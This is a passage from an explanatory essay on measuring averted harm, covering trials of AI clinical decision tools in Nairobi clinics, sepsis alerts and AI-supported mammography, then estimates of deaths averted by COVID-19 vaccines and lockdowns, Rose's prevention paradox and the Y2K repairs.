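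Tesla's choice of unit, miles between crashes, can also mislead. Waymo's safety page gives an example of two systems that each go 250,000 miles further between crashes than their benchmarks. The system that goes a million miles, compared with a benchmark of 750,000, has 25% fewer crashes per mile, while the one that goes 500,000, compared with 250,000, has 50% fewer.

Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because most other driverless-car companies publish little or no mileage. They recommend that regulators require every company to report its miles by month, place, and whether a person was supervising.

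## Trials of AI tools that catch medical errors

Waymo has to take its baseline from records of other people's driving. A hospital can create its own by giving an AI tool to a random group of patients or clinicians and withholding it from the rest. This is easier to justify than releasing a random share of blocked payments, because the patients without the tool still get the usual care. Researchers then compare how often patients in the two groups come to harm:

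absolute risk reduction = risk without the tool − risk with the tool

number needed to treat = 1 ÷ absolute risk reduction

The number needed to treat is the average number of patients a tool must be used on for one fewer to come to harm. If 5% of patients suffer a serious complication under usual care and 4% do with the tool, the absolute risk reduction is one percentage point and the number needed to treat is 100. The relative reduction is 20%, as it would be if the risk fell from 0.5% to 0.4%, but the number needed to treat would then be 1,000. Like other trial results, these measures are net, so any harms the tool causes offset those it prevents.

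For a tool that interrupts staff, the number of interruptions matters too:

alerts needed to prevent one harm = alerts per patient × number needed to treat

If the tool in the first example raises 30 alerts for every 100 patients, staff must deal with 30 alerts for each complication prevented.

Even a large trial can leave the number needed to treat very uncertain. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a trial with 15,965 hospital patients in which software analysed electrocardiograms. For a randomly chosen group of patients, the software warned the doctor when it predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of that group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others, so the number needed to treat was about 143. If the groups were equal in size, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points, which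 gives a number needed to treat between 77 and about 1,000. The reduction came mainly from patients the software had classed as high risk, as one would expect if the warnings caused it.

### Fewer errors in Nairobi clinics

Trials of language models have mostly counted errors instead of deaths. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of AI Consult, a tool used at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship but is not a doctor. AI Consult sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer has to acknowledge a red alert but can ignore its advice. OpenAI paid for the study, and most of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda.

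In early 2025 Penda switched the tool on for a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits to 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table gives the results for the last seven weeks, after Penda had begun coaching clinicians to use the tool.

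| Outcome | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction (percentage points) | Number needed to treat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in taking the patient's history | 32% | 8.8 | 11.3 |
| Error in ordering tests | 10% | 3.6 | 27.8 |
| Error in diagnosis | 16% | 5.5 | 18.1 |
| Error in treatment | 13% | 7.2 | 13.9 |
| Patient not feeling better eight days later (whole study) | 12% | 0.5 (could be chance) | About 200 |

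Korom and colleagues estimate that across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits and treatment errors in 29,000. The first four rows count errors in notes, however, and the study found no clear change in how patients fared. The ratings imply that about 57% of visits without the tool involved a treatment error, yet only 4.3% of the patients Penda reached by phone were not feeling better. Devex, a news site on global development, nevertheless recalled in 2026 that the results had felt like a turning point for a field waiting for evidence about health outcomes.

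The raters saw only the notes, and by the end of the study clinicians with the tool were writing longer ones, about 600 characters compared with 490. A fuller note can make the same care look better. Two doctors rating the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, although random disagreement is more likely to hide a difference between the groups than to create one. When GPT-4.1 rated the notes, the reduction in treatment errors was 22%, compared with 13% when doctors rated them. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the figure may be higher because AI Consult had already trained clinicians to write notes that a language model would rate well.

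Patients' answers are also a poor measure of care. Only about 39% responded to the call. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those given only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they had wanted the medicines. A patient with a cold will usually feel better within eight days with or without a needless antibiotic, so recovery doesn't show whether the prescription was appropriate.

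### A trial that measured treatment failure

A second experiment at Penda used patient outcomes as its main measure. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. When the paper was published in June 2026, the NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, which supported the work, called it one of the first randomised trials of whether generative AI improves patient outcomes. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits but had no role in the design or analysis.

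Research assistants phoned patients after 3 and 14 days, and six Kenyan family physicians then decided whether treatment had failed. Neither group knew which clinicians had the tool. Treatment counted as failed if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw clinicians with the tool and 401 saw clinicians without it. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more. The best estimate of the number needed to treat is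 therefore 200, but the tool may have had no effect.

Penda has 400,000 visits a year, so five fewer failures per 1,000 would mean 2,000 fewer a year, with an interval from 5,200 fewer to 400 more. The earlier study's figure was 29,000 fewer treatment errors. The trial also found that notes were better with the tool. Among 2,000 visits that the physicians reviewed, the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher with it. Better notes do not guarantee a similar improvement in patients' health.

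The trial could have missed a real benefit for several reasons. Penda did not reward or pressure clinicians to use the tool this time, and in the 2025 study the reduction in treatment errors before coaching began was only 4%, which could have been chance. The trial also started four days after the earlier study ended. Korom and colleagues had found that clinicians learned to avoid triggering red alerts in the first place, so if some of the trial's control group had used the tool that spring, they may have kept the better habits.

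Fourteen days is also too short to measure some prevented harms. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult helped her notice an infant's heart murmur she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed a heart problem and started treatment. That may spare the child serious harm years from now, but it would probably not change whether treatment failed within two weeks.

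The most important limit is size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true change in risk from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly this many patients:

patients per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall in treatment errors from 57% to 50% takes about 800 visits per group, while detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1.5% takes about 10,800 per group. The trial's planners increased their sample size by half because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. With that increase, detecting the fall in failures from 2% to 1.5% would take more than 32,000 patients across both groups. The planners had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures. Detecting modest changes in deaths and hospital stays was estimated to take more than 100,000 patients.

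This arithmetic helps explain why researchers keep choosing errors as their main outcome. MedPath's *Prospective Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Artificial Intelligence Model in Critical Care Outcomes* lists a planned American trial of a language model in intensive care, with 1,000 patients and a combined count of medical errors as its primary endpoint. According to ClinicalTrialsFind, the model is ChatGPT-5 and the researchers expect to finish collecting the main data in December 2028. If 20% of such patients die under usual care, a trial of that size could reliably detect a fall in the death rate only if it dropped to about 13% or lower. *Nurse-Led Large Language Model Chatbot for Predicting and Preventing Complications*, by Salini, Ajee and colleagues (2026), describes a planned trial of a chatbot for people recovering from heart bypass surgery. That trial is aimed more directly at patients'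 health.

### From a caught error to an averted injury

If a study has counted only errors, an analyst who wants the number of injuries needs a chain of fractions like the one for blocked events:

injuries averted = errors flagged × share corrected because of the flag × share nobody else would have caught × share that would have injured the patient − injuries caused by the tool's own advice

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits from 2024, when Penda's clinicians had to press a button to consult an earlier version of the tool. The physicians found safety concerns in 547 of the clinicians' initial notes. They considered harm unlikely or not to be expected in just over half of these (243 and 51), moderately likely in 211 and certain in 42.

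The earlier version also gave harmful advice in 115 visits, and in 67 of them clinicians put at least part of that advice into their final notes. It reduced or removed an existing risk in 118 visits. If the risks were equally serious, the net benefit was 51 visits after subtracting the 67. Follow-up found no injuries from the harmful advice, so reducing or removing the existing risks may not have prevented many injuries either.

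When an AI tool catches a medical error, somebody else might have caught it in time anyway. In many places a pharmacist checks a prescription before the patient gets the medicine, and Chinese standards require this for every prescription. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* cites research in which rigorous checks reduced medication errors and the resulting injuries by more than half. Errors still get past these checks. According to *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, 70% of the medication errors that harm patients arise at the prescribing stage.

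Even a correct alert adds little if the doctor has already noticed the problem and ordered a test. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* discusses a widely used model from the health-records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model reportedly identified 87% of high-risk patients, but only 53% when researchers restricted it to data from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

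Clinicians also ignore alerts. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. In Penda's randomised trial, physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 195 and partly followed 573. During the 2025 study, an infant with low oxygen died after AI Consult had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. At that stage the alerts did not appear reliably on clinicians' screens, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. A count of flagged errors would include this case even though the infant died.

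In this example, which uses round numbers, some of them invented, a tool issues 1,000 alerts, of which 920 are sound, and clinicians correct 500 errors because of them. Pharmacists or nurses would have caught half of those errors anyway, and a tenth of the other 250 would have injured the patient, so the alerts prevent 25 injuries. If the tool's bad advice causes one injury, the net figure is 24, or one injury prevented for about every 42 alerts. A vendor that counted every correction as a prevented injury would report 500, about 21 times the net figure.

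A randomised trial that counts injuries does not need these estimates. Pharmacists, nurses and distracted clinicians work in both groups, so the difference between the groups already reflects their effect on injuries.

### Mammograms and overdiagnosis

A screening tool can find more disease without preventing more harm. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the patient. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to unnecessary surgery or drugs. Suppose ordinary screening finds eight cancers in a group of women, and two of those patients die. With AI, doctors find the same eight cancers and two harmless ones, and the same two patients die. Doctors have found 25% more cancers, and survival among diagnosed patients has risen from 75% to 80%, but nobody has lived longer and two women have had needless treatment.

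The Swedish MASAI trial used an outcome less vulnerable to this problem. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to one of two kinds of screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI scored each mammogram's risk, sent it to one or two radiologists depending on the score, and marked suspicious areas.

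The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. These cancers are usually found because they cause symptoms, so few are overdiagnosed. If AI finds dangerous tumours early, fewer interval cancers should appear later.

HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 cancers compared with 93. If the difference is real, AI-supported screening prevents one interval cancer for roughly every 4,800 women screened. But chance could easily produce a difference of 11, and the 95% interval runs from about 37 fewer cancers to 15 more. The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI-supported screening was not worse than the usual method by more than a set margin, and it passed. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes them as saying that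 the study "was not powered to show superiority". An article on the cancer news site ecancer nevertheless opens by stating that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%.

The number of cancers found at screening rose by much more than the number of interval cancers fell. Earlier results showed a 29% increase in cancers found at screening, mainly small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, while radiologists had 44% less reading to do, according to Nordic Life Science's *AI*. In the control group, screening found 73.8% of all cancers detected by the end of follow-up, a share called sensitivity. With 93 interval cancers in that group, this implies that screening found about 262. A 29% increase would be about 76 more, compared with only 11 fewer interval cancers.

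Most of the other 65 or so cancers would presumably have turned up at a later screening or never. Finding a cancer earlier may have allowed gentler treatment or saved the woman's life, but finding one that would never have turned up was overdiagnosis. The trial can't yet distinguish the two. If AI mostly finds cancers earlier, the AI group should have fewer left to find in later rounds, whereas a surplus that never shrinks would point to overdiagnosis. Kristina Lång, who led the research, said that studies of future screening rounds would help establish the long-term benefits and risks, according to Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening*.

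Sensitivity does not solve the problem, because overdiagnosis raises it:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

In the MASAI breast-screening trial, sensitivity (the share of cancers found at screening rather than between screenings) was 73.8% without AI and about 80% with it. Sensitivity would still have risen to 78% if all 76 extra cancers found with AI had been harmless and the number of interval cancers, those found between screenings, had stayed at 93. The trial gives good evidence that AI can save radiologists' time without missing more cancers, but it does not yet show how many deaths or serious illnesses AI prevented.

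### Sepsis alerts answered quickly and slowly

The best-known claim that a medical alert saved lives comes from a comparison that was not randomised. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), which searches hospital records for signs of sepsis. In 2022 they reported on its use at five hospitals. Among sepsis patients whom TREWS had flagged, the risk of death was 18.7% lower if a clinician had confirmed the alert within three hours. Because TREWS was in use for every patient in the comparison, the result shows how outcomes differed between quick and slow responses, not whether having TREWS reduced deaths.

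The two groups may also differ in other ways, as firms with and without multifactor authentication do. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* notes that a small or overwhelmed care team might answer alerts late and also provide worse care in general. In the following invented case, how quickly alerts are answered doesn't affect anyone's survival.

| Wards | Alert answered within three hours | Alert answered later |
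|---|---|---|
| Well staffed (10% die) | 700 patients, 70 deaths | 300 patients, 30 deaths |
| Overstretched (20% die) | 400 patients, 80 deaths | 600 patients, 120 deaths |
| All | 1,100 patients, 150 deaths (13.6%) | 900 patients, 150 deaths (16.7%) |

Patients with quick answers are 18% less likely to die, almost exactly the published figure, simply because more of them were on well-staffed wards.

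Unless researchers treat early deaths separately, a patient who dies two hours after an alert that nobody has answered also counts as a slow response, which can exaggerate the benefit of responding quickly. If doctors respond fastest to the patients who look sickest, the comparison will instead understate that benefit. The Johns Hopkins team adjusted for as many such differences as it could, and still described the result only as an association.

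Even if responding quickly to alerts saves lives, it takes a lot of work. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, the sepsis alert system TREWS raised 31,591 alerts over two years. Clinicians evaluated 89% of them and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those evaluated. If quick responses saved one in 30 patients with confirmed sepsis, for example, staff would have to evaluate about 79 alerts promptly for each life saved.

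Some later accounts describe the association as an effect of the system. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared the device on 30 April 2026, and FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) records the decision as "substantially equivalent". A manufacturer can meet that standard by showing that its device is as safe and effective as one already on the market, without a trial showing fewer deaths. The trade magazine 24x7 reported the clearance and cited a Johns Hopkins release that credited the system with reducing hospital deaths by nearly 20%. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* stays closer to the study, reporting an 18% lower risk of death when clinicians acted on the alerts.

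Other research makes a benefit plausible. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 review, combined 18 studies of sepsis alerts of various kinds and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used them, though it too describes this as an association. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only 3 of 11 studies of machine-learning alerts had measured their effects in practice, and only one of the three was randomised. In that trial, at a hospital in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care. At that rate, hospitals would need to use the alert for about 12 sepsis patients for one more to get antibiotics within an hour. The number would be higher for one more patient to survive, since many would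 have lived with slower treatment.

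## Epidemiology's estimates of averted deaths and the prevention paradox

Once most of a country has been vaccinated, researchers no longer have a comparable unvaccinated group like the one in a trial. People who remain unvaccinated differ in age, health and habits, and they catch the disease less often because the people around them are protected. Epidemiologists therefore have to calculate how many people would have died without the vaccine. *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health* estimates that vaccines against 14 pathogens averted 154 million deaths between 1974 and 2024. Two prominent estimates of the deaths averted by COVID-19 vaccines over the same early period differ by a factor of 13.

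### Multiplying people, risk and effectiveness

The simpler method is a product, like the chain from blocked payments to prevented losses. Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2024), in *Global estimates of lives and life-years saved by COVID-19 vaccination*, divide the world's population by age and calculate for each group:

deaths averted = people vaccinated × share who would have caught the virus × infection fatality rate × effectiveness against death

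The infection fatality rate is the share of infections that end in death, including infections nobody detected.

Of the 598 million people in their sixties during the Omicron period (December 2021 to October 2024 in this study), 275 million, or 46%, had a vaccine dose before they ever caught the virus. Ioannidis and colleagues assume that all 275 million would have caught it eventually, that 0.17% of infections would have been fatal, and that the vaccines prevented half of those deaths. Multiplying these figures gives about 232,000 deaths averted.

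For the period before Omicron, they assume that only 20% would have caught the virus, but that it was three times as deadly and the vaccines prevented 75% of deaths. These assumptions give about 209,000 averted deaths for the same age group, but their table has 195,000, which fits an effectiveness of 70%. Correcting this to 75% would raise the worldwide total by only 3%.

People who had COVID-19 before their first dose count for a fifth as much, because a second infection was less dangerous. The groups add up to 2.5 million deaths averted by October 2024, and changing one assumption at a time gives a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million. The version published in 2025 has the same total and range, according to Scimex's *COVID-19 vaccinations likely averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024*. The total does not subtract deaths caused by the vaccines, but Ioannidis and colleagues put deaths from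 well-established side effects at roughly 20,000, so subtracting them would barely change it.

### Comparing people who all sought a test

Trials can supply the last factor in the product, effectiveness, but researchers have to keep measuring it because protection fades and the virus changes. They can't just compare illness among vaccinated and unvaccinated people. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* explains that people who readily seek medical care are more likely to get vaccinated, to avoid infection in other ways, and to get tested when ill.

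The test-negative design reduces this problem by including only people who came to a clinic with similar symptoms. As *Designs for Vaccine Studies* describes it, the clinic tests everyone for the disease, and researchers compare the odds of vaccination in those who test positive with the odds in those who test negative:

effectiveness = 1 − (odds of vaccination among positives ÷ odds of vaccination among negatives)

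Here is an invented example with 900 patients.

| Test result | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated | Odds of vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |
| Negative | 400 | 200 | 2 |

The odds ratio is 0.25, so the vaccine is 75% effective. The patients who test negative have some other illness, such as a cold, and they show how common vaccination is among people who go to the clinic. The method works only if the vaccine has no effect on those other illnesses.

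If half of the unvaccinated people stay at home whatever illness they have, both numbers in the unvaccinated column halve and the estimate stays at 75%. But if they stay at home only when they have a cold, the clinic sees 100 unvaccinated patients with negative tests instead of 200, and the estimate rises to 87.5%. According to *COVID-19 vaccination status and testing rates in Finland*, differences in testing habits can cause bias, but this bias does not affect outcomes such as death or admission to intensive care. *The need for a clinical case definition in test-negative design studies* reports that researchers had validated the design extensively for influenza, but used it widely for COVID-19 before examining whether it suited that disease.

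The traditional test-negative design also measures protection only against symptomatic infections, as *Test-Negative Designs with Multiple Testing Sources* points out. People without symptoms can still infect others, so the design cannot show how much a vaccine slows the spread of a virus.

### Running the epidemic again without vaccines

A transmission model includes the infections that vaccinated people would otherwise have passed on, which the simple product leaves out. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) modelled 185 countries and territories from 8 December 2020 to 8 December 2021. In its model, people of each age move from susceptible to infected to recovered, and eventually become susceptible again as immunity fades.

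For each country, the researchers adjusted the level of transmission over time until the simulated deaths matched the real ones. This level is the number of people one infected person would infect if nobody were immune, so it reflects people's behaviour and the rules in force. They reran the model with the same transmission levels but no vaccines, then subtracted the deaths in the first run from those in the second.

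They did this once with officially reported COVID-19 deaths and once with excess deaths, meaning deaths from any cause beyond the number expected in a normal year. Excess deaths include COVID-19 deaths that nobody recorded as such, but for many countries the excess death figures are estimates.

| Deaths used to fit the model | Deaths in the year without vaccines | Deaths averted | Prevented fraction |
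|---|---|---|---|
| Reported COVID-19 deaths | 18.1 million | 14.4 million | 80% |
| Excess deaths | 31.4 million | 19.8 million | 63% |

In another run, the vaccines protected recipients but did not slow transmission. They still averted 15.5 million of the 19.8 million deaths, so indirect protection accounts for about a fifth of the deaths averted.

The estimate's weak point is its assumption that transmission would have been the same without vaccines. Many rich countries lifted restrictions in 2021 because most adults had been vaccinated. In the simulation without vaccines, they lift them anyway, and people keep mixing while deaths climb far above anything they had seen. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour would probably have changed, but they made no adjustment because they could not predict how. Their figure therefore estimates only how many more people would have died without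 vaccines if everyone had behaved as they actually did, which is narrower than the headline suggests.

### Where the thirteenfold gap comes from

Watson and colleagues' lower estimate is 14.4 million averted deaths, and Ioannidis and colleagues' estimate is 2.5 million. These totals understate the disagreement because the smaller one covers almost three more years. Ioannidis and colleagues place 57% of their averted deaths in the Omicron period, which leaves only 1.1 million before Omicron, a thirteenth of Watson and colleagues' figure.

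The next table raises their assumptions to the top of the ranges they consider plausible. The last row multiplies the three changes together.

| Assumption changed | From | To | Deaths averted before Omicron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 1.1 million |
| Effectiveness against death | 75% | 85% | 1.2 million |
| Infection fatality rate (people in their sixties, for example) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.7 million |
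| Share who would have caught the virus | 20% | 40% | 2.2 million |
| All three | | | 3.8 million |

Declining vaccine effectiveness explains little of the gap between the two estimates. Ioannidis and colleagues suspect that Watson and colleagues used effectiveness estimates made before protection had faded, but even a perfect vaccine would raise the figure of 1.1 million averted deaths by only a third.

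Fatality rates matter much more. At the rates Ioannidis and colleagues use, about 14.8 million people would have died if everyone on Earth had been infected once before Omicron. Watson and colleagues estimate that 18.1 million would have died in a single year without vaccines, even though they leave out China. Their model must therefore produce more deaths per person, through higher fatality rates, overcrowded hospitals or repeated infections.

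The fatality rate also affects how many people appear to have been infected already. When a model has to match a fixed number of deaths, a higher fatality rate implies fewer past infections, so more people can still be infected when the model is rerun without vaccines. Under-reporting has a similar effect, because a country that recorded few of its COVID-19 deaths appears to have had few infections. Ioannidis and colleagues instead start from a review which estimated that 44% of the world had caught the virus by mid-November 2021, when 53% had received a vaccine dose. If vaccination and past infection were unrelated, only 30% of the world (53% of the remaining 56%) had a dose before any infection, and most of the benefit went to this group.

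Ioannidis and colleagues leave out indirect protection, arguing that the vaccines' effect on infection was modest and faded quickly. Subtracting a fifth from 14.4 million still leaves about 11 million, ten times their figure.

The true number probably lies between Ioannidis and colleagues' estimate and Watson and colleagues'. Ioannidis and colleagues cite a study that estimated 1.6 million deaths averted in 34 European countries and territories by March 2023. They also cite Savinkina, Weinberger and colleagues (2024), who estimated 1.18 million in parts of Latin America and the Caribbean by May 2022 in *Estimated Deaths Averted in Adults by COVID-19 Vaccination*. Together, these regional figures exceed Ioannidis and colleagues' own total of 2.5 million, though both are also model estimates. Watson and colleagues' figures are likely too high, because governments and frightened citizens would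 almost certainly have responded to 18 million deaths in a year.

### Lockdowns and voluntary caution

How people would have behaved without restrictions was also central to the dispute over lockdowns. *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues, 2020) estimated that government restrictions in 11 countries had averted 3.1 million deaths by 4 May 2020. The estimate assumes that without restrictions the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, would have stayed at its initial level of about 3.8. It therefore assumes that nobody would have stayed at home without an order.

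The paper calls this scenario "illustrative only" and says that it overestimates deaths by ignoring voluntary changes in behaviour, but may also underestimate them by ignoring overcrowded hospitals. The estimate was presented less cautiously elsewhere. In Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths*, Flaxman said it was "clear to us" that the measures had saved about that many lives. *The coronavirus response* reports that the Belgian state used the study in a legal case to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 people.

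Jamison, Bundy and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing the impact on COVID-19 mortality of self-imposed behavior change*, used phone-location data from 13 European countries to find when people began moving around less. Where this happened before any stay-at-home order, it lowered the daily growth in deaths by 9.2 percentage points about 18 days later. Government closures lowered daily growth by 14.0 points. The two effects are hard to separate completely, since people may stay at home because they expect an order.

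Small differences in daily growth compound. If daily deaths grew by 25% a day for 30 days, they would end up 808 times as high as they began. If voluntary caution lowered that growth rate by 9.2 percentage points, they would end up 82 times as high. In this illustration, a baseline that leaves out caution overestimates the last day's deaths about tenfold.

The critics also objected to how Flaxman and colleagues divided the credit among government measures. Their model lets the reproduction number change only when a government introduces a measure, so it has to attribute a gradual fall to one measure or another. *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (2020) adds that the model favours a few large changes over several small ones. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2024) reports that when the model allowed the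 reproduction number for England to change smoothly, it showed infections already falling before the first lockdown. A separate survey that asked people with antibodies when their symptoms had started also suggested this earlier fall.

Wood and colleagues estimated daily infections in ten countries by working backwards from daily deaths, allowing for the three weeks or more that typically pass between infection and death. Infections began to fall at the moment of lockdown in only two cases, the first Belgian lockdown and the second Italian one. They argue that the sequence of rising deaths, lockdown and falling deaths doesn't prove that lockdown caused the fall, because governments lock down only while deaths are rising and every wave ends eventually. Their results are still consistent with lockdowns having made infections fall faster.

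Another criticism is that the virus runs out of people to infect. Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020) make this point in a commentary with the same title as the original paper, *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*. Wood and colleagues show that it matters more when people differ, because the most sociable and susceptible catch the virus first, which slows its spread among the rest. By their formula, a virus with a reproduction number of 3.8 eventually infects 98% of people if everyone is alike, but 58% with the variation that one study estimated for England and Scotland.

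*The SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic in High Income Countries Such as Canada*, a paper opposed to lockdowns, cites a re-estimate that allowed for such differences and cut the 3.1 million averted deaths to 132,400. A drop from 98% to 58% could not by itself explain a 23-fold reduction. It seems the figure could be that low only if immunity did much to end the first wave, but Flaxman and colleagues estimated that only 3% to 4% of people had been infected by May, and a large Spanish survey closely matched their estimate for Spain.

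Researchers who compared Sweden, which had restrictions but never a full lockdown, with other countries disagreed about whether lockdowns averted deaths. A model from Imperial College had predicted about 35,000 first-wave deaths in Sweden under similar conditions, and the country had fewer than 6,000. Bradde, Cerruti and Bouchaud (2020), in *Did lockdowns serve their purpose?*, lined up countries' death curves by the start of lockdown, found that only Sweden's departed from the common shape, and concluded that lockdowns worked. *Impact of national lockdown on COVID-19 deaths in select European countries* (2020) found fewer deaths than in Sweden's no-lockdown case only for Germany and the United States, no difference for Denmark and Norway, and more deaths for five other countries, perhaps because they had locked down late. A country without the measure is a good comparison only if its epidemic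 would otherwise have followed a similar course.

### Large benefits that few people notice

Even an undisputed benefit can be too small for any one person to notice. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose called this the prevention paradox, in which a measure that greatly benefits a population "offers little to each participating individual" (quoted in *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine*). He reasoned that a large number of people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* gives the example of alcohol, where moderate drinkers account for most of the harm because there are so many of them.

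Suppose 50,000 people in a city of a million have a 2% risk of a disease and the other 950,000 have a 0.2% risk. The first group will have 1,000 cases and the second 1,900. A treatment that halves the first group's risk prevents 500 cases. A measure that lowers everyone's risk by a quarter prevents 725, but each person in the larger group has a one in 2,000 chance of benefiting.

*Combating Disease Mongering* cites Rose's warning that a population-wide measure exposes everyone to its side effects while few can gain from it. People also have little reason to take part, and *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* adds that public support may be weak as a result.

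COVID-19 vaccination fits only half of Rose's description. Ioannidis and colleagues estimate that it took 5,400 doses to avert one death. For people under 30, they put the figure at about 100,000, assuming that this group received a sixth of all doses, but their table implies about 1.1 million. The benefit to each young person was therefore tiny, as Rose described. The other half of his description, that most deaths come from the many people at low risk, does not fit, because people aged 60 and over were 14% of the world's population and accounted for 90% of the deaths averted.

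### The year-2000 computer repairs

In popular use, the prevention paradox means instead that successful prevention makes the danger look exaggerated. The usual example is the Y2K bug. Many older programs stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. Estimates of the worldwide cost of repairs range from about $300 billion (The Conversation, *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*) to as much as $500 billion (Quiggin, 2005, *The Y2K scare*). When only minor faults appeared on 1 January 2000, many people decided that the threat had been invented. Thomas (2017), who had led Deloitte's international work on the problem, argued that the consequences would have been far worse without the repairs.

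The quiet new year cannot decide between these views. Bayes' rule shows why:

odds that the danger was real, after = odds before × (chance of quiet if the danger was real and repairs worked ÷ chance of quiet if there was no danger)

Both chances are close to one, so their ratio is too, and the odds barely change. Quiggin noted that supporters of the repairs could always credit them with the absence of failures, which makes the claim as hard to refute as many claims about computer security. Sceptics make the same mistake when they treat that absence as proof of a hoax.

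Places that did little are more informative, because the two views predict different outcomes there. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. Much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing, as did many small firms and schools in English-speaking countries. Supporters of the repairs expected trouble. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany, and the American and Australian governments planned to evacuate embassy staff from some countries. Quiggin reports that hardly anything went wrong. "We expected there to be some significant blowouts," a bank's Y2K representative said in *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*.

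Suppose that unprepared countries had a 20% chance of a quiet new year if the danger was real, and a 95% chance if it was not. Someone who began with even odds that the danger was real should lower that probability to about 17% after seeing those countries have a quiet new year.

Defenders of the repairs offered two explanations for the quiet new year in unprepared countries. The first was that these countries depended less on computers. Quiggin calls this absurd for Italy, and adds that countries with older systems should have had more trouble. The second was that software companies distributed their patches worldwide, so countries that did little still benefited from work done for others. If that raised the chance of a quiet new year in unprepared countries from 20% to 60%, the probability that the danger was real would be about 39% instead of 17%.

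Shared patches protected unprepared countries, much as vaccinated people indirectly protect their unvaccinated neighbours. Those countries are therefore a poor guide to what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything. But they still show how little Australia gained by doing so much more than Italy, and Quiggin asks why Australia should not have relied on other countries' work too.

The Y2K problem could also have been something between a catastrophe and a hoax. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) dismissed the stories of falling planes but held that date errors in business systems were a real risk and that many had occurred. In surveys before the new year, more than 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K faults, and the public noticed almost none of them. Quiggin takes this as evidence that most organisations could have waited and fixed faults as they appeared, except in a few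 critical systems that had to run without interruption.

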